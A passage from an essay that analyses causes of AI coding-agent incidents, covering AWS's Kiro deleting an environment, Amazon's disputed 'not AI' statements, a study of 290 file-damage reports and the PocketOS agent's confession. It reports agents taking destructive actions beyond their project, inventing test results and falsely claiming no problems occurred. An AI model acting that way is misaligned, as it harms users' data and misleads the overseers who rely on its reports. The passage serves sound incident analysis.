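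AWS names a hidden, or "latent", race condition as the root cause. In the model, this flaw is the missing second check before the late worker writes. Both the flaw and the delay that exposed it are but-for causes, and the definitions give no basis for singling out the flaw. Calling it the root cause is still reasonable as a decision about what to repair, since AWS can add a check but cannot prevent every delay.

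Deleting the plan in force also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no worker could apply a new plan. Engineers had to restore the record by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m. The failure of the automatic repair is therefore another but-for cause of the record still being empty at 2 a.m.

The recovery also caused some harm. To relieve an overloaded system, engineers limited the number of requests to start new virtual machines, and customers whose requests exceeded the limit received errors. Both the limit and the empty record hours earlier were but-for causes of those errors. Few people would blame the engineers, who were trying to end the outage.

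### An agent's change and an engineer's permissions

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, an AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and Amazon's reply. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

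Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It also denied that a second event had affected AWS, although the newspaper's sources described one involving another AI tool.

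Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved, but called its involvement "a coincidence". If the newspaper's sources are right about the deletion, three variables are enough to model the outage. K means that Kiro deletes the environment, P means that the engineer's role permits the deletion, and O means that the service goes down, with O = K and P. The service would have stayed up that day if the permissions had been narrower or if Kiro had not requested the deletion, so both the permissions and the request are but-for causes, and both are also causes under the modified definition. It is therefore true both that the agent caused the outage and that the permissions were wrong, so the words "not AI" are mistaken.

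Amazon mainly argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. That may well be true in general, but it does not show that anyone else would have deleted the environment on that occasion. Even if the engineer would otherwise have deleted it by hand, this would be another case of preemption, and Kiro's action would still be a cause under the modified definition.

After the incident, AWS required a second person's review for access to live systems. The Decoder argues that this fits poorly with the explanation of user error. However, a second reviewer could catch either a person's mistake or an agent's, so the rule is consistent with both explanations.

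The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), another AI-generated entry, describes Kiro's changes as unauthorised and "central to the events", but the newspaper's sources said the engineers had allowed the tool to make changes. The difference matters for accountability because an agent that exceeds its permissions requires a different fix from one that uses overly broad permissions.

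### Advice from an outdated wiki

A similar dispute followed several outages of Amazon's retail website in March 2026. Amazon said only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

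According to Amazon, the outage required the outdated page, an engineer who acted on it, and systems that let the error spread. Each of these is a but-for cause. So is the tool's advice, unless the engineer would have made the same mistake without it, for example by reading the wiki directly. Even then, the advice is a cause under the modified definition if we hold fixed that the engineer did not read the page. Amazon's statement gives no evidence about what the engineer would have read without the tool, so it doesn't support the objection that the tool was only the route by which the bad information arrived, as when an agent chooses which of two workers will delete a folder.

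*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting the document was prepared for. The removal could have been a correction or an attempt to protect Amazon's AI products, and comparing the two versions is not enough to tell which.

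### What 290 reports of file damage contain

Single cases do not show how often causes combine like this. Zhong and colleagues gathered the largest collection of evidence on damaged files, 290 public reports about coding agents from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub, a site for sharing code, supplied 205 of them as issues, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US database of security flaws (11). They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

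The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They read 100 reports by hand to define labels for effects and causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own for those 100, reviewed the rest, and refined the definitions.

The figures on effects cover the 207 incidents and attacks, without those where the relevant fact was unknown:

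- **Where the harm occurred**: 42% of reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. This consisted of system files (15%), the user's other files (14%), and secrets such as passwords (13%).
- **How the agent reacted**: in 68%, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21%, it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.
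- **Whether the user could recover**: 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable.

The researchers could assign more than one cause to a report. Across all 290 reports, they identified the model as a cause in 168, the harness (the program that carries out the model's commands) in 218, and the user's approval of actions in 105. These counts add up to 491, so at least 101 reports had more than one of the three causes. The PocketOS case also had more than one of them, and the hosting company's interface was a further cause.

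These labels are judgements about what went wrong, and nobody re-ran the sessions to test them. The scheme also has no category for another actor that changed the same files. If a colleague's script had deleted a file and the user had blamed the agent, the labels could not have recorded the script as a cause.

### Who reports, and what they leave out

People report damage that they notice and find worth reporting. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but users who never noticed would not have filed a report. The cases where the affected user stayed unaware came from security researchers. Likewise, people rarely complain when an agent notices its mistake and repairs it in time, so the 68% figure describes reported failures, not agents' behaviour in general. Comparing products by their number of reports also requires knowing how much people use each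 one.

Even a detailed report usually lacks the records needed to test a claim about what caused an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that incident databases rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. They want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. For PocketOS, such records could show whether the agent saw other tokens, which would help settle the verdict on F. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still "nascent".

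An incident can also destroy evidence of its cause. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that, while rebuilding a test environment, treated links to other folders as ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted about 48,000 live files. This also damaged the project's version history, which could have shown who had changed what.

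The people who know most about an incident often have something to gain from a particular explanation. When Crane wrote his post, PocketOS had already contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab's account of the deletion also advertises Railway's safer ways of connecting agents. Statements against a party's own interest, such as Railway's admission that its interface deleted volumes with no way to restore them, therefore deserve more weight.

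News reports can introduce errors. In the PocketOS case, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) described Cursor as operated by Anthropic, and Leib called it Railway's code editor. Cursor belongs to neither company. Anyone modelling the incident from either report would attribute two separate causes to the same company.

### An agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this reply as "the agent on the record, in writing", and many news reports repeated it.

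The reply is not evidence of what caused the deletion, because the agent wrote it afterwards in response to a question that assumed it was at fault. The explanation may match whatever produced the action, or only be a plausible account of the session. The agent also had no way to find out why Railway's interface lacked a delay or why PocketOS had kept the token in that file.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three moves in which an agent on a grid walked into a wall. When the researchers asked the model about each situation, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three moves are very few, but they show that a model can state a fact correctly even when its action did not reflect that fact. An agent that later says it knew a rule may therefore be right about the rule, but its answer does not show that the rule played any part in its decision.

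Denials are no more reliable. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased a file and immediately afterwards stated that no problems had occurred.

A confession can still suggest what to check. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not looked up whether the volume was shared between environments, and its tool log should show whether that is true. It also cited a rule against destructive "git commands" (commands for managing versions of code), but the deletion request was not a git command, so the agent may not have broken the rule as written. An investigator should check whether the rule was still in the model's input at the time, since Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which instructions had dropped out during a long session. If the rule was missing, they could restore it and re-run the session several times on an isolated copy of the system to see whether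 the agent still sent the deletion request.
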